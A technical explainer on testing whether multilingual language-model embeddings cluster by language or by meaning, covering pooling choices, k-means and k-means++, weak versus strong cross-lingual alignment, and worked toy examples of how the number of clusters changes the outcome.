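# Using k-means clusters of sentence embeddings to test whether a model's features are language-specific or semantic

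## Sentence embeddings, k-means and the question they are used to answer

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in more than one language. The network computes vectors (long lists of numbers) for every sentence it processes, and sentences that are alike in some respect tend to get vectors that lie close together. Which respect that will be is not obvious in advance. For example, a researcher might collect 200 sentences, half in English and half in Spanish, with half of each language's sentences about football and half about cooking. The researcher could then sort their vectors into two groups with k-means, a standard procedure for sorting points into a chosen number of groups. K-means uses only the vectors, with no labels for language or topic. It may return an English group and a Spanish group, or a football group and a cooking group with both languages in each.

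The first result suggests that the model keeps each language in its own region of the vector space, and the second suggests that it places sentences with related content together whatever their language. The difference matters for transfer, which is whether what a model learns in one language carries over to others. A filter that learned to catch dangerous requests from English examples has in effect drawn a boundary through the vector space, and that boundary may miss Spanish requests if they lie somewhere else entirely. *CREST* (2025) builds on this concern by averaging the embeddings of translated safety prompts for each of 100 languages, clustering the averages, and using the clusters to guide the transfer of a safety guardrail between languages.

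Researchers call the general property cross-lingual alignment. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) defines it as "the meaningful similarity of representations across languages" and argues that a model needs a trade-off between language-neutral and language-specific information. That seems right, because a model that didn't represent the language of a question could hardly answer in that language, so finding language information in the vectors is not a sign of a defect.

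### From a sentence to a vector

The network cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then recomputes these vectors in sequence, and at each layer a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes the whole output as a block of layers × tokens × dimensions. In a model with 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions, a ten-token sentence produces 327,680 numbers.

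k-means needs one vector per sentence, all of the same length. So the researcher picks a layer and then collapses the tokens into a single vector, a step called pooling. The result is a sentence embedding: one vector that stands for the whole sentence, taken from a chosen layer.

Whether a model's features look language-specific or semantic can depend a good deal on the layer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares the similarity of translation pairs with that of unrelated pairs at each layer, and finds that the gap is especially large in the middle layers.

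There are three common ways to pool. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens at layer $\ell$:

$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state. This makes sense for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the full sentence. Special-token pooling instead keeps the hidden state of a marker that the software adds to the text. In BERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions at once, this marker is called CLS and comes at the start.

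Mean pooling gives every token equal weight, so it dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out. Using the last token's hidden state can instead lose information from early tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) proves that an early token's influence on the final hidden state is at most a constant times the weight linking the two positions, which can shrink quickly with depth. In its tests, last-token embeddings got sharply worse as texts grew longer, while mean pooling held up better. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025), the hidden state of an added end marker did consistently worse than that of the ordinary last token on English clustering tasks.

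Using CLS pooling has helped to reverse a published conclusion. Singh and colleagues reported that translations grow less similar at deeper layers of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, while Muller and colleagues reported that they grow more similar. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reran both analyses on 10,000 sentence pairs for each of five language pairs and found the decline only when they combined CLS pooling with one similarity measure. They then checked how often an English sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation. With CLS pooling, accuracy was almost zero in the lowest layers and stayed about 0.3 below that of mean pooling in later layers. They attribute this to mBERT's training, which uses CLS as a summary of the sentence only at the last layer, so at other layers it is little more than another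 token.

*DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) finds that CLS pooling works better than mean pooling for a current family of search models. Those models are trained through the CLS vector, so the two findings are compatible. A sensible rule is to use the pooling method a model was trained with, and the mean if it wasn't trained to produce a sentence vector. No pooling method should be expected to remove language differences entirely, since *Steering beyond Language* (2026) finds language-specific variation under both last-token and mean pooling.

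### The k-means algorithm

k-means works on any set of vectors $X$. A centroid is the mean of a group of vectors, and the algorithm shuffles vectors between groups until the centroids settle:

1. Choose the number of groups, $k$.
2. Place $k$ starting centroids, usually on randomly chosen data points.
3. Assign every vector to its nearest centroid.
4. Move each centroid to the mean of the vectors now assigned to it.
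5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no vector changes group.

The quantity it tries to make small is the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centroid, with $C$ the set of centroids:

$$\varphi = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

Steps 3 and 4 can only lower $\varphi$, so no grouping can recur. Since $n$ vectors allow at most $k^n$ groupings, the process must stop. Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, give this argument and add that the final grouping's $\varphi$ can exceed the lowest possible value by any factor.

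For example, suppose four sentences lie at the corners of a rectangle, one for each pairing of language and topic, with the languages 4 units apart and the topics 2 units apart. Grouping by language gives $\varphi = 4$ and grouping by topic gives $\varphi = 16$, so the language grouping is better by the algorithm's own standard. But if both starting centroids fall on English sentences, one about football and one about cooking, each Spanish sentence joins the English sentence on its own topic. The centroids then move to the midpoints, and the clusters stop changing. With random starting points, k-means ends in the topic grouping one time in three, and anyone who saw only that run would conclude that the vectors group by meaning.

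Arthur and Vassilvitskii's remedy, k-means++, changes only step 2. It picks the first centroid at random and each later one with probability proportional to $D(x)^2$, the squared distance from point $x$ to the nearest centroid already chosen. In the rectangle, the chance of the bad start falls from one in three to one in ten. In general, the expected $\varphi$ is at most $8(\ln k + 2)$ times the best possible value, or about 21.5 times for two groups. Results in practice are usually much better than this bound.

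The other remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the lowest $\varphi$. Two k-means++ runs on the rectangle would both fail once in a hundred tries. Restarts from random points are less dependable when there are many groups. Arthur and Vassilvitskii ran each method 20 times on artificial data with 25 well-separated groups. The best random-start run reached a $\varphi$ of about 25,700, while k-means++ averaged 15.8. Random starts tend to merge some groups, and later steps never separate them.

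The number of k-means runs is worth checking when repeating the test, because scikit-learn's widely used *KMeans* initializes with k-means++ and makes only one run by default. Researchers mostly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, whereas k-means also depends on vector length. Scaling every vector to length one removes this mismatch, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

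### Kinds of cross-lingual training

Cross-lingual training here means any training on more than one language that could lead a model to represent them together. It comes in four main kinds.

mBERT and XLM-R, which covers 100 languages, are each a single network with one vocabulary. They learn to predict words in text from many languages without being told which sentences are translations of each other. According to *Multilingual Models*, a page in the documentation of the SBERT embedding library, both models place sentences with the same content at different locations depending on the language.

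One way to train a sentence encoder is on translation. The encoder compresses a sentence into one vector, and a decoder produces the translation from that vector. LASER was trained this way on parallel text in 93 languages.

Contrastive training on translation pairs pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together and pushes the vectors of other sentences away. LaBSE used 6 billion translation pairs in 109 languages, and *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) trains on a weighted sum of a contrastive and a translation objective. Contrastive training can also use other kinds of pairs. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) describes using search queries and the passages that answer them, so a model described as contrastively trained may or may not have been trained on translations.

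*Distillation from a one-language teacher.* Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, start with a good English embedding model $f$ and train a multilingual student $g$ to copy it. For each English sentence $u_i$ with translation $v_i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the student's vectors for both should match the teacher's vector for the English, so training makes this average squared distance small:

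$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert g(u_i)-f(u_i)\rVert^2+\lVert g(v_i)-f(u_i)\rVert^2\Big)$$

These methods differ in which sentences they place close together. In Reimers and Gurevych's tests, LaBSE and LASER were the best at finding exact translations in large collections, scoring 93.5 and 93.0 against 88.6 for the strongest student model. The student was better at judging how similar two sentences in different languages are, scoring 83.7 against 73.5 for LaBSE and 67.0 for LASER. A model can therefore be excellent at matching translations but mediocre at placing two different sentences about football near each other.

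Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) find in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that a single rotation can map the hidden states of one monolingual model onto those of another, although the two were never trained together. So some of the common structure may come from the languages themselves, though most researchers attribute any shared space to joint training.

### The test as a recipe

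With these parts in hand the test is short to write down:

1. Take a parallel corpus, a set of sentences each given in several languages with the same meaning.
2. Compute a sentence embedding for every version, with the same layer and the same pooling throughout.
3. Run k-means, with restarts, and preferably for more than one $k$, since the number of groups affects which differences show up.
4. Compare the groups with the language labels, and separately with the content labels.
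5. Read the sentences in each group.

The test depends on a parallel corpus because translation gives every language the same mix of content. If the English sentences came from sports pages and the Spanish ones from cookbooks, clusters that separated the languages would also separate the topics, and we couldn't tell from any score which difference had produced them. Suitable collections include Europarl (proceedings of the European Parliament), United Nations documents and TED talk subtitles, and the OPUS website gathers parallel text for hundreds of language pairs. Some corpora are mined, meaning that software paired sentences it scored as likely translations. Human translations are safer for this test because pairing errors would look like failures of the model.

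Step 4 also needs content labels, which most parallel corpora lack. *SIB-200* (2023) supplies topic labels for sentences from FLORES-200, which professional translators translated from English into about 200 languages. It labels individual sentences because one article can cover several topics. *MVL-SIB* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 1,004 sentences, seven topics and 205 language varieties. An English–Spanish test would have 2,008 vectors, each with a known language and topic. Every version except the English is a translation, which is a limitation because translated text may differ from text originally written in the same language.

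The closest published case to this recipe is *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026), which used k-means clusters for a different purpose: to replace missing language labels when removing language information from embeddings. The paper used Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian, and compared the clusters with the true languages on a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means no better than chance. On German and French texts, all ten embedding models scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so the clusters matched the languages almost exactly.

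On a set of 2,784 law articles in all three languages, scores ranged from 1.00 for four models to 0.00 for one that had scored 0.98 on the two-language texts. Another model scored 0.57, the value that results when one cluster holds a single language and a second holds the other two. The score of 0.00 rules out a split by language, but without content labels for the articles, it doesn't show that the clusters were based on meaning.

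Two other recent studies suggest opposite answers, though neither ran k-means on parallel sentences. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) took 400,000 sentences, each in three languages, and checked whether a sentence lay closer to random sentences in its own language than to its own translations. It found three clear language clusters. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) used HDBSCAN, which groups points by dense regions instead of centroids, and grouped its results into 30 broad topics, most of which mixed languages. It used BGE-M3 embeddings, chosen because they were better suited to clustering than the alternatives. The debates were ordinary mixed-language proceedings, without matching translations of the speeches.

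## What makes a cluster language-specific or semantic

A cluster is language-specific if nearly all its sentences are in one language, and semantic if its sentences have related content. A cluster can have both properties or neither. Suppose the English–Spanish collection now covers football, cooking and elections. k-means could then return any of four kinds of cluster:

| Languages | Content | Invented members |
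|---|---|---|
| One | One topic | Spanish sentences meaning "Peel the potatoes", "Add salt to the water" and "Bake the bread" |
| One | Many topics | Spanish sentences meaning "Peel the potatoes", "The keeper saved the penalty" and "The mayor lost the election" |
| Several | One topic | "Peel the potatoes" in English, "Add salt to the water" in Spanish |
| Several | No shared meaning | "The final was in 1998" in English, "This recipe dates from 1975" in Spanish |

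Only a mixed-language cluster with one topic suggests that the model places related content together across languages. The Spanish cooking cluster shows grouping by topic only within Spanish, although it is easy to misread as the same evidence because all its members are recipes. A model that kept the two languages completely apart would also produce this cluster if $k$ were large enough to split each language's region by topic.

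With a parallel corpus, one can quickly check which clusters contain the English translations of the cluster's sentences. If the translations form their own English cooking cluster, the embeddings group sentences by topic within each language but still keep the languages separate. The sentences in the cluster of 1998 and 1975 share only a year written in digits.

### Topic, translation and surface form

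"Related content" could mean the same topic or the same statement. For example, "The Left Party adopts its program for the European elections in Bonn" and the same sentence with "refuses" in place of "adopts" share a topic and nearly all their words, but they contradict each other.

The example comes from Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*. They had GPT-4 write four such lookalikes for each sentence in a set of German and French news, then checked whether embedding models placed the sentence closer to its true translation than to any of the lookalikes. The five models succeeded between 87% and 94% of the time on average, with LaBSE the best, compared with 20% for guessing.

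Matching sentences to their translations can be too easy a test if none of the wrong candidates resembles the right one. Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023) note in *xSIM++* that encoders quickly reached zero errors on FLORES-200 for many language pairs, and that its sentences overlap little in meaning. An encoder that captured only the rough subject of a sentence could often pick out the translation. They therefore added about 43,000 altered copies of 997 English sentences, with names or numbers replaced or the meaning reversed ("in good shape" became "in bad shape"). The harder test correctly predicted which of two encoders would find better training data for translation systems in 72% of comparisons, while the original test did so in 35%.

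k-means with a handful of clusters is really a test for topic. If it splits the 2,008 English and Spanish vectors from SIB-200 into seven groups, the average cluster has about 287 members, and a sentence can share a cluster with its translation merely because both are about sport. Testing for exact translation would take about 1,004 clusters of two, and at that point it is simpler to search for each sentence's nearest neighbour.

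Surface form consists of the features of a string that one can identify without understanding it, such as its letters, length and punctuation. A parallel corpus doesn't control for surface form, because translation preserves some of it. Short sentences usually have short translations, and question marks and numbers such as 1998 usually carry over. So a sentence and its translation can land in the same cluster for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

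### Hard cases

Names complicate the distinction because they are part of both a sentence's meaning and its surface form. Among lookalikes that differed from the original by one word, Michail and colleagues found that replacing a proper noun lowered similarity more than replacing any other kind of word, in both languages and all five models. A mixed-language cluster of sentences about Nadal may therefore depend heavily on the shared string "Nadal".

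Adding a language that spells the name differently helps. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, examined token vectors before any layer has changed them. In mT5, a multilingual model from Google, the nearest neighbours of "Nike" included its Japanese, Arabic and Korean spellings. In XLM-R, they were mostly other brands and names in Latin letters. Numbers clustered together in mT5 but were scattered in XLM-R, so the risk of a cluster forming around digits probably varies by model. One could test for this by changing the numbers in a sentence, as Chen and colleagues did, and checking whether the sentence moves to another cluster.

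Cognates (words with a common ancestor) raise a similar problem when they look alike. But resemblance is not a reliable guide to meaning. *Semantic Drift in Multilingual Representations* (Beinborn and Choenni, 2020) mentions the cognates "father" and Italian "padre", which look little alike, and "gift", which means poison in German. Even a correct translation can lose some associations. "Pupil" can be translated into Spanish as "pupila", but "pupila" suggests only the eye, not a schoolchild.

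A cluster whose members share words across languages may still be semantic. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained bilingual models, varying how much vocabulary the two languages shared and how similar the shared tokens were in meaning. Overlap of any kind led to embedding spaces that captured meaning across the two languages, and the effect was much weaker when the vocabularies had nothing in common. Shared strings may therefore help a model learn to represent meaning jointly. A better sign that a cluster is superficial is that it leaves out translations that have no words in common with its members.

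A cluster that looks language-specific may actually reflect script. Wen-Yi and Mimno could separate tokens by writing system with 99.2% accuracy in XLM-R and 93.3% in mT5, even though neighbouring tokens in mT5 are often translations of each other. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, a classifier that predicted language from sentence embeddings was almost perfect on Thai, the only language in the data with Thai script. It scored no higher than 0.77 out of 1 on Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in Devanagari. An English–Thai split therefore doesn't show whether the model separates languages or scripts. English and Spanish are a better pair because they share a script. FLORES-200 also has a few languages in two scripts, such as Kashmiri in Arabic and Devanagari.

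Sentence length matters especially with mean pooling. Each token makes up a quarter of the average in a four-token sentence, so a full stop or a name affects the embedding far more than it would in a forty-token sentence. Running the test separately on short and long sentences would show whether a cluster is due to length.

Register, the style of language used in a particular setting, is harder to separate from content. "The debate is closed" and "I thank the Commissioner for her answer" share a parliamentary style more than a topic. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* repeats its Europarl analysis on TED talks for this reason, with similar results.

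Some strings have more than one correct language label. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. If a parallel corpus contains it in both languages, the model produces the same vector for both copies. The pair will always share a cluster, whatever the model has learned, and will look like evidence that the cluster is semantic. It is best to remove identical pairs before clustering. Corpora that pair Indonesian with Malay, or Croatian with Serbian, are likely to need the same step.

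### Weak and strong alignment

Researchers usually measure cross-lingual alignment with pairs of sentences instead of clusters. *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant et al., 2020) distinguishes weak from strong alignment. Applied to translations, alignment is weak if a sentence is closer to its translation than to any other sentence in the translation's language, and strong if it is closer to its translation than to any other sentence in either language.

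Hämmerl and colleagues put this in symbols. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, and let $s$ measure similarity. Weak alignment requires

$$s(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i} s(u_i, v_j)$$

and strong alignment also requires

$$s(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i} s(u_i, u_j)$$

The score is the proportion of pairs that pass.

The rectangle of four sentences from the k-means example shows the difference between language-specific and semantic clusters. Suppose the two football sentences are translations of each other, as are the two cooking sentences. The middle column of the table below gives the original distances, and the last column swaps the gap between languages and the gap between topics.

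| From the English football sentence | Languages 4 apart, topics 2 apart | Languages 2 apart, topics 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| To its Spanish translation | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| To the Spanish cooking sentence | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| To the English cooking sentence | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Weak alignment | Passes | Passes |
| Strong alignment | Fails | Passes |
| Best split into two clusters | By language | By topic |

Both spaces pass the weak test, yet their best clusterings are opposite. k-means has no language labels, so it can group a sentence with others in the same language instead of with its translations. The strong test also allows same-language matches. A good weak score is therefore a poor guide to what k-means will return. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) similarly notes that weak alignment between words can be high while the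 two languages lie far apart. In its experiments, strong alignment correlated better than weak alignment with transfer between languages.

Roy and colleagues trained a version of mBERT to match questions with answers in 11 languages, with each pair in a single language. It scored 0.85 when the candidate answers were all in the question's language, on a scale where 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. When the candidates came from all 11 languages, it scored 0.23. A simple classifier could tell the model's English embeddings from its Chinese ones with 99.2% accuracy. Training on cross-language pairs raised the mixed-language score to 0.66 and cut the classifier's accuracy to 54%, close to guessing, but lowered the same-language score to 0.79.

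*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the two criteria on short Hindi stories, each with two possible endings. At layer 14, 92.9% of the stories passed a weak test, in which versions in different languages had to be more similar when their endings matched than when they differed. Only 64.9% still passed when the matching versions also had to be more similar than two versions in the same language with different endings. This second test is demanding because the two same-language versions are identical up to the last sentence. The gap between the pass rates might well have been smaller with unrelated sentences.

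Failures of strong alignment also affect search. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) finds that many multilingual embedding models rank irrelevant English documents above correct ones in the language of the query. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which wrong results in the query's own language take up top places in the ranking even when the collection has the same passages in every language. It uses a sparse autoencoder to remove language information.

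Strong alignment doesn't guarantee mixed-language clusters. For example, 1,000 English sentences could each be at distance 1.41 from every other, with all their Spanish translations shifted by 1 unit in the same new direction. Every sentence is then closer to its translation than to anything else, so the space passes the strong test perfectly. But splitting the vectors into two clusters by language gives $\varphi = 1{,}998$, while any split that keeps translations together gives $\varphi = 2{,}496$. The language difference is the same for every pair, so one split removes all of it, whereas the differences in content point in many directions and no single split removes much of them. Real sentences share topics, which gives k-means more to find, but the example shows that nearest neighbours can fall in different clusters.

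*There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) constructs spaces of this kind by attaching a language vector to each concept's vector. It proves that the resulting space has strong alignment as long as the language vectors are closer together than any two concept vectors are. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. Every vector in such a space encodes its language, and its nearest neighbours are still its translations.

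*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses "weak alignment" differently, to mean similarity that rises with how related two sentences are, whether or not they are translations. This meaning is closer to what topic clusters require.

### Clusters and features

k-means puts each sentence in exactly one cluster. A feature is a property that a model represents internally, often taken to be a direction in its vector space, and one sentence can have many. "¿Quién ganó el partido?" ("Who won the match?") is in Spanish, is about football and is a question, and its vector may represent all of this at once. An English–Spanish split with $k = 2$ means that language accounts for a large part of the distances between sentences. It doesn't mean that the model lacks a football feature, or has a separate one for each language.

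A classifier can use features that k-means misses. k-means weights every dimension equally, but a classifier can learn to give little weight to directions that only mark the language. Hämmerl and colleagues argue that this is why transfer can work even when the full vectors are poorly aligned. A safety filter trained on English could therefore catch dangerous requests in Spanish even if k-means divides the embeddings neatly by language.

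Separating the features is difficult in practice. *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint* (2024) trains two small networks on sentence embeddings, one to extract a vector for meaning and the other a vector for language. With an earlier training method, the language vectors extracted from LaBSE still matched English sentences to their translations with 87% accuracy, so they contained a good deal of meaning. Adding a penalty that pushes the two vectors towards right angles reduced this accuracy to 8%, while that of the meaning vectors stayed at about 96%.

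## What k-means returns when both language and meaning vary

Each embedding in a parallel corpus depends on both the language and the content of its sentence, but each run of k-means returns only one grouping. If the corpus is balanced, with each sentence appearing exactly once in every language, we can calculate which grouping to expect.

### Splitting the variation

Suppose there are $n$ sentences in $L$ languages, and let $e_{ij}$ be the embedding of sentence $i$ in language $j$. Any such embedding is the sum of four vectors:

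$$e_{ij} = m + \lambda_j + \mu_i + r_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of all the embeddings. The language offset $\lambda_j$ is the centroid of language $j$ minus $m$. The meaning part $\mu_i$ is the mean of all $L$ versions of sentence $i$, again minus $m$. The remainder $r_{ij}$ is whatever the other three leave over. The total squared distance from the overall mean then splits into three pieces:

$$\sum_{i,j}\lVert e_{ij}-m\rVert^2 = n\sum_j\lVert\lambda_j\rVert^2 + L\sum_i\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i,j}\lVert r_{ij}\rVert^2$$

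The offsets sum to zero over the languages and the meaning parts sum to zero over the sentences, so the cross terms cancel and the split is exact. If some translations are missing, the cross terms generally don't cancel, and there is no longer a unique way to divide the variation between language and meaning.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured these shares for words instead of sentences, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. For words on their own, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation and language for 25.7%, with 29.6% left over. Putting each word into the English sentence "I saw a … near the river" lowered the language share to 3.8% and raised the concept share to 64.4%. The surrounding words were the same for every language, which presumably made the vectors more similar.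 The shares therefore depend on the input as well as the model, and wrapping every sentence in the same English prompt could make language look less important than it is.

The names of these components are also slightly too simple, because translating a sentence changes its tokens and wording, and possibly how the model represents the content. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore calls the differences between translations "language-associated variation", and distinguishes a stable offset between languages from the movement of each item as its language changes. Only the stable offset goes into $\lambda_j$. Effects of translation that vary between sentences go into the remainder, so centring by language (subtracting each language's centroid) doesn't remove them.

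K-means tries to minimise $\varphi$, the variation left inside the clusters. Since the total variation is fixed, the grouping with the lowest $\varphi$ also explains the most variation. Grouping by language explains only the language piece, while giving each sentence and its translations their own cluster explains only the meaning piece. In Mathewson's isolated words, 101 clusters by concept would leave 55.3% of the variation unexplained, and 135 clusters by language would leave 74.3%. Concept is therefore the better grouping with that many clusters, but these figures don't determine what k-means would return with two clusters or ten.

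### Eight sentences

A small example shows how language and meaning compete. Suppose we have a question and a statement on each of two topics, each written in two languages. We can place the eight resulting vectors at $(\pm a, \pm t, \pm s)$, where the first coordinate gives the language, the second gives the topic, and the third distinguishes the two sentences within a topic.

Let $a=3$, $t=2$ and $s=1$. The overall mean is at the origin, so language contributes $8 \times 9 = 72$ to the total squared distance from it, topic $8 \times 4 = 32$ and sentence type $8 \times 1 = 8$, for a total of 112. The best grouping into two clusters is by language, which leaves 40 unexplained. Splitting by topic leaves 80, and separating questions from statements leaves 104.

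But the topics still lie 4 units apart in each language and account for more than a quarter of the variation. Centring by language sets the first coordinate to zero, which reduces the total variation to 40 without changing the distance between topics. Splitting by topic then leaves a variation of only 8 within the clusters, so k-means returns a football cluster and a cooking cluster, each containing both languages.

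Asking for more clusters does not give the same result. With $k=4$, the best grouping leaves a total squared distance of 8, and its clusters are English football, English cooking, Spanish football and Spanish cooking. Each cluster contains only one topic, which is evidence that the vectors carry topic information, but the languages remain separate. No value of $k$ above 1 mixes the languages in this example, because a sentence's nearest neighbour is always the other sentence on the same topic in the same language.

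Now swap the sizes of language and sentence, so that $a=1$, $t=2$ and $s=3$. Geometrically this is the same box with its axes renamed, so the total is still 112 and the lowest possible $\varphi$ is the same for every $k$. The clusters are quite different:

| $k$ | Lowest $\varphi$ | Clusters when $a=3$, $t=2$, $s=1$ | Clusters when $a=1$, $t=2$, $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | Everything together | Everything together |
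| 2 | 40 | One per language | Questions and statements, with both languages and both topics in each |
| 3 | 24 | One language whole, the other split by topic | Questions whole and statements split by topic, or the reverse |
| 4 | 8 | One per combination of language and topic | Each sentence with its translation |
| 8 | 0 | Single vectors | Single vectors |

In the second version, two clusters don't separate the sentences by language or topic. Each cluster mixes the languages, so someone checking only for that might call it semantic, although its members have in common that they are all questions. At $k=4$, each cluster contains one sentence and its translation. The languages begin to separate only at $k=5$, when these pairs start to split.

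At $k=3$ in the first version, k-means keeps one language whole and divides the other into football and cooking. Dividing either language gives exactly the same $\varphi$, so which one is divided depends only on the starting centroids. A run that divides only Spanish therefore doesn't show that the model represents topics in Spanish but not in English. A few more runs and a different $k$ are needed before interpreting lopsided clusters like these as a difference between languages.

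### Readable features that k-means misses

In the second version, language accounts for 8 of the 112 units of variation, or 7%. The best groupings with two, three or four clusters don't separate the languages at all, even though the sign of the first coordinate identifies the language of every sentence. Each vector is also closer to its own language's centroid (3.6 units away) than to the other's (4.1). *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* applies a similar nearest-centroid test to real embeddings and finds that most sentences are closer to their own language's centroid. The test uses the language labels to locate the centroids, so it can detect an offset that k-means would miss.

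Small, consistent offsets of this kind may well be common. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained classifiers to predict language from the hidden states of six models, and the classifiers were more than 90% accurate at every layer except the initial embedding layer. If k-means returned mixed-language clusters at one of those layers, it would be wrong to conclude that the model had discarded information about language.

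Conversely, single-language clusters don't show that meaning is absent. Cui, Fern and Dy, in *Non-Redundant Multi-View Clustering Via Orthogonalization*, look for further groupings by clustering the data, projecting out the directions that represent those clusters, and clustering what remains. With 624 photographs of 20 people, the first round grouped the images by person and the second by pose. With 1,041 university web pages, the first round grouped the pages mostly by type (such as course or student pages) and the second loosely by university. Even the best-matched university had only 138 of its 255 pages in one cluster.

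In the first version of the eight sentences, their method would split the vectors by language, remove the first coordinate and then find the topics. This would centre the vectors by language without using labels. The result would be less clean if the first clusters only partly matched the languages.

At $k=2$, k-means doesn't always split the data by the largest source of variation, although it has so far. In the earlier example of 1,000 English sentences and their uniformly shifted Spanish translations, meaning accounts for 80% of the variation, but splitting by language gives a lower within-cluster sum of squares than any split that keeps translations together.

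With few clusters, k-means tends to favour a source of variation that is concentrated in a few directions over a larger one that is spread out. This gives language an advantage, because the offsets of $L$ languages span at most $L-1$ directions, as *Beyond Accuracy* notes for its eleven languages. In Mathewson's measurements, ten directions held 66.6% of the variation among the language offsets for isolated words, but only 40.1% of the variation among the concept centroids.

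Something similar seems to happen in Llama-2-7B. *Steering beyond Language* compared each of 1,500 sentences in 18 languages with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. The translation was on average 85.6% as far away as the unrelated sentence, though the unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of the comparisons. If those comparisons are typical, the decomposition implies that meaning accounts for more of the variation than language does (at least for vectors scaled to length one, since the remainder adds equally to both sums). Yet a two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed pronounced clusters by language. The map was made with t-SNE, which mainly preserves near neighbours, so it doesn't establish what k-means would return.

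### Choosing the number of clusters

The answer can change with $k$, but we cannot choose $k$ simply by minimizing $\varphi$. As Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016) point out in *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*, adding clusters can always lower $\varphi$ further, until every vector has its own cluster and $\varphi$ is zero.

A popular alternative is the elbow method, which plots $\varphi$ against $k$ and looks for the bend where further clusters stop helping much. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, shows that the plot looks much the same for three well-separated groups as for points spread evenly over a square. The apparent bend also depends on the scale of the axes, which is arbitrary. Schubert recommends older criteria such as the variance ratio criterion, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. For $N$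 vectors it is

$$\text{VRC}_k = \frac{(\varphi_1-\varphi_k)/(k-1)}{\varphi_k/(N-k)}$$

where $\varphi_1$ is the total variation and a higher value is better. For the eight sentences it is 10.8 at $k=2$, 9.2 at $k=3$ and 17.3 at $k=4$, and it falls again after that. So the criterion recommends four clusters. It does so in both versions, though, because it depends only on $\varphi$, and four clusters keep the languages apart in one version and pair up translations in the other. A criterion like this can find a $k$ that suits the shape of the data, but only the labels show whether the clusters follow language or meaning.

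A dataset may also have more than one good $k$. Schubert generated data with 25 groups, some of which touched, and found that the largest improvement came at 8 clusters and the last worthwhile one at 25. Both were reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail. Multilingual text is likely to be similar, with languages at one level, topics at another and individual sentences below both.

A test should run k-means over a range of $k$ and report how well the clusters match the languages and the topics at each value. For the English–Spanish version of SIB-200, the range should include 2 (the languages), 7 (the topics) and 14 (their combinations). Testing only $k = 2$ favours the language partition, which needs exactly two clusters. If the topic match rises at 14 while each cluster still contains only one language, the model probably organises topics within each language, as in the first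 version of the eight sentences.

### The shapes k-means expects

The eight sentences suit k-means because their groups have equal size and equal spread. *The next‐generation K‐means algorithm* shows that minimising $\varphi$ is equivalent to finding the most likely groups when each group is a round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and all the clouds have the same variance. Embeddings needn't meet any of these conditions, and each departure can change whether the features appear language-specific or semantic.

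**Roundness.** Raykov and colleagues give an example with three clearly separate, elongated groups where the correct grouping has a higher $\varphi$ than a plainly wrong one. Restarts can't fix this, because even a perfect search would return a wrong grouping. K-means also splits a single stretched cloud that contains no groups. Cutting a Gaussian cloud in half explains $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance perpendicular to the cut, so k-means with two clusters cuts across the longest direction. If that direction tracked sentence length, one cluster would contain short sentences and the other long ones, even though lengths vary continuously.

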